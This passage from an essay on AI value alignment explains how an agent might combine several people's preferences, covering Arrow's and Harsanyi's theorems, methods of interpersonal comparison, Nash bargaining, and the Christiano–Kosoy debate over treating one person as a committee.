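- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
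- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two options in the result depends only on how people rank those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the result always follows.

Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and at least two people.

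Majority voting can fail to produce a ranking. If three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The choices of one person whose ranking varies from day to day can form the same circle. Giving points for position avoids circles but violates independence. Say a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. If Ann ranks X, W, Z and Bob ranks Z, X, W, then X beats Z by 3 points to 2. If Ann ranks X, Z, W and Bob ranks Z, W, X, then Z beats X by 3 to 2, although neither of them has changed their mind about X and Z.

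Arrow wanted a procedure that people could choose before anyone knew their preferences, so it had to work for every possible set of rankings. The elicitor already knows the rankings. The economist Ian Little objected early on that if tastes changed, there would be no reason for the new social ranking to resemble the old one. An elicitor who agrees can drop independence and look for a good way to combine the rankings people actually have. But the remaining conditions may not narrow the choice much. Ann and Bob disagree about all three pairs, so respecting unanimity doesn't exclude any of the six possible rankings.

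The agent can also avoid a circle by leaving some pairs unranked. Eckersley recommends this for similar impossibility results about populations in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, and proves that leaving only one pair unranked is never enough. In the voting example, if the agent ranks A above B and B above C, transitivity puts A above C, so it can't leave A and C unranked. It has to leave at least two of the three pairs unranked.

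According to *Ethics without numbers* (Nebel, 2023), the most influential diagnosis of Arrow's impossibility result is Amartya Sen's, that Arrow's procedures have too little information. Arrow used only rankings because he thought it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. A procedure that receives everyone's utilities on a common scale can satisfy counterparts of all his conditions, for example by adding up the utilities. Without a common scale, tripling all of Ann's ratings must leave the result unchanged, and no procedure can satisfy all the conditions.

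### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a more encouraging theorem. It assumes that each person satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that the agent acting for them does too. It also assumes that whenever everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the agent. The agent's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the people's,

U = *c*₁*u*₁ + *c*₂*u*₂ + … + *c*ₙ*u*ₙ

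apart from a constant that affects no choice.

The second assumption means that the agent's rating of a lottery depends only on each person's expected utility. Tossing a coin to choose between two lotteries averages each person's expected utility, and it must average the agent's rating too. A rule that always preserves averages in this way has to be a weighted sum.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, replaces the condition about indifference with the condition that if everyone prefers one option to another, the agent must too. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that a machine should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.) A commenter shows how an agent can break this condition by weighting people differently on different topics. A woman values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for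 breast cancer at 15, and a man values them at 100 and 150. An agent that counts the man's opinion twice on prostate cancer and the woman's twice on breast cancer gets 210 for the first cure and 180 for the second. It chooses the prostate cancer cure, although both people prefer the breast cancer cure.

Concern for equality can have the same effect. Suppose Ann and Bob each rate a fourth future, V, at 0.4. An agent that scores each future by the rating of whoever does worse in it gives V 0.4 and gives X and Z 0. A coin toss between X and Z therefore has an expected score of 0, so the agent chooses V. But Ann and Bob would both prefer the toss, which is worth 0.5 to each of them.

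The agent could instead work out each person's expected utility first, and judge each option by whoever does worse. It would then prefer the toss to V, as both people do. But it would also prefer the toss to X and to Z, and no agent that maximises expected utility can prefer a lottery to every one of its prizes.

Another commenter thought that fairness may require this sort of preference. Suppose one agent wants 90% of the universe turned into paperclips and another wants 90% turned into staples. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of success. A helper that makes paperclips leaves the second agent worse off than fighting would, whereas a coin toss gives each agent a 50% chance. One reply was that nobody should promise to leave everyone at least as well off, since freeing a slave makes the kidnapper worse off. That is a good reason to reject the promise as a general rule, but it doesn't explain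 why the helper should be indifferent between tossing a coin and picking a winner when neither agent has done anything wrong.

The theorem does not determine the weights. Tripling Ann's ratings and dividing her weight by 3 produces the same agent. Under the post's version, the weights can be 1 for Ann and 0 for Bob, because an agent that follows only Ann's preferences still prefers whatever they both prefer. The theorem also takes the population and its preferences as fixed. If they can change, people have an incentive to create, destroy or alter others so that the total favours them.

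Sen doubted that the theorem had much to do with utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being. According to a commenter on *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, his objection was that Harsanyi never connected utilities measured by lotteries with how well people's lives go. Ruth's 0.7 for teaching, for example, may reflect a dislike of risk. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) replies by starting from a utilitarian ranking of outcomes without risk. It proves that any observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must judge those outcomes by a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. So the theorem bears on well-being if one already has a measure of it to add up. An elicitor who only wants to satisfy preferences can set Sen's objection aside, but still needs the weights.

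*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) extends the theorem to people whose rankings are incomplete, such as someone who can't compare a surgeon's life with a cellist's. It represents each person by a set of utility functions, and the agent by a set of ways of adding people's utility functions together.

### Choosing a common scale

Economists have often simplified the problem by assuming that everyone has the same self-centred preferences, as Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, points out. One utility function can then serve for everybody. When people differ, someone has to choose a method of comparison:

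| Method | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Full range | Each person's worst possible future counts as 0 and their best as 1 | One extreme wish shrinks everything else the person wants |
| Familiar outcomes | The gap between two ordinary outcomes, such as a broken finger and a healthy one, counts as 1 for everyone | A pianist may mind a broken finger far more than a singer does |
| Money | A preference counts for as much as the person would pay to satisfy it | The rich count for more |
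| Impartial observer | Someone imagines having an equal chance of being each person | Different observers may compare the same two lives differently |
| Bargaining | The agent multiplies together everyone's gains over having no agreement | Whoever manages better without an agreement gets more |

Ann's and Bob's ratings already run from 0 to 1 over the three futures. Suppose Bob also wants to live forever, and prefers immortality to X ten times as strongly as he prefers Z to X. If immortality is rated 1, his ratings of X, Y and Z become 0, 0.06 and 0.1. Adding Ann's ratings gives totals of 1, 0.66 and 0.1, so Bob's desire for an unattainable future leads the agent to choose X.

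Harsanyi used the impartial observer to argue for equal weights. *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* explains that someone with an equal chance of being anyone would maximise the average of everyone's utilities. But this observer first has to compare being Ann in X with being Bob in Z. If the observer thinks Ann would gain three times as much from her favourite future as Bob would from his, they will choose X. Equal chances justify counting people equally only once the observer has some other way to put their utilities on one scale.

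John Nash's bargaining rule needs no common scale, because tripling Ann's ratings triples every product and leaves their order unchanged. If both would get 0 without an agreement, the products are 0 for X, 0.36 for Y and 0 for Z, so Y wins. If Ann could get 0.5 on her own and the agent may use lotteries, the rule gives a 37.5% chance of X and a 62.5% chance of Y. Ann then expects 0.75 and Bob 0.375. Ann gets more because she has a better alternative to an agreement, whether or not she deserves it.

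Some comparisons look unfair only because of the scale. Critics of adding utilities often worry about a "utility monster", a being that gets so much more utility than everyone else that an agent would give it everything. The forum post on CEV replies that the agent can multiply the monster's utilities by a small number. This works if the large numbers result only from the choice of scale, but not if the monster really does gain more than other people from each meal, because multiplying by a small number would then understate its gains.

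The comparison doesn't have to be exact. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) finds that even very weak assumptions about how people's well-being compares can narrow the choice to a relatively small set of options. If the elicitor knows only that Ann's weight is between 0.8 and 1.25, Y is best. If her weight could be anything from 1 to 3, the elicitor can rule out Z but can't choose between X and Y.

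### How Ku combines people

Ku's program uses a social welfare function to merge the utility functions of different brains, which *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* compares to finding a centre of gravity between them. The first version uses ordinal utilities, so Arrow's theorem applies and the program has to violate at least one of his conditions, most likely independence, since dividing an outcome more finely can change the compromise. Finding a centre also requires a measure of distance. If the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently, then every ranking of X, Y and Z without ties has a total distance of 3 from Ann's and Bob's, so the total doesn't favour any of them. Ku plans to extend the utilities to lotteries, which would show the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes, but the program would then need a common unit across brains.

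Having everyone reflect first doesn't remove the need to combine their preferences. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, observes that theories that make moral facts depend on the preferences of a community of ideal advisers still have to combine those preferences.

### Is one person a committee?

Some of these choices already arose in the one-person case. Armstrong's robot needed a convention to compare objects on the belt with objects in the bins, Ku's program has to merge one person's possible continuations, and Pettigrew weighs a person's earlier and later selves. Christiano and Kosoy discussed how similar the one-person and many-person cases are.

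Kosoy claimed that a committee with an efficient compromise acts as if it maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities. To find the weights, the elicitor treats the committee like a single rational agent. Such an agent's choices are consistent with a range of utility functions, and the range usually narrows as the choices become more complex, so the elicitor can pick a function near the middle. If Ann and Bob agree on Y, Ann's weight is between 2/3 and 3/2. If they turn down a new future that she rates at 0.7 and he rates at 0.5, her weight is at most 1. Kosoy therefore saw no difference in principle between an imperfectly rational person and an imperfectly rational committee, since limited thinking could explain the errors of both.

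Christiano objected that real committees are rarely so efficient. Suppose Ann and Bob quarrel until the deadline and end up with V, although both prefer Y. No positive weights on their utilities make V the best choice. What they would settle on if they kept talking may depend on who speaks first or tires sooner. Christiano would let the members deliberate and use the result, which requires predictions about them but no theory of how committees are built.

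Kosoy also conceded that a fair bargain over today's options may stop being fair when an agent can offer more options. Suppose the elicitor has settled on a weight of 0.8 for Ann, and the agent discovers a future that she rates at 5 and Bob at 0. This future scores 4, against 1.08 for Y, so the agent chooses it, although Bob would never have agreed to that.

A person does seem to differ from a committee here. If Ann's ambition is fully satisfied and her love of comfort isn't satisfied at all, she may regret it, but nobody has been cheated. Her love of comfort also may not have a complete utility function of its own, and it can't exist apart from her. So assuming a single person removes the question of fairness between people.

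Restricting elicitation to one person removes the question of weights only if that person has settled how much each of their competing desires counts. Ann trades off ambition against comfort every day, so the elicitor can infer a weight from her choices, which would be impossible for two strangers who have never had to choose together. But her choices may reflect which craving is hardest to resist, just as a committee's decisions may reflect who shouts loudest. If Ann stays in bed every morning, the elicitor still has to decide whether she values comfort that much or just finds it hard to get up.
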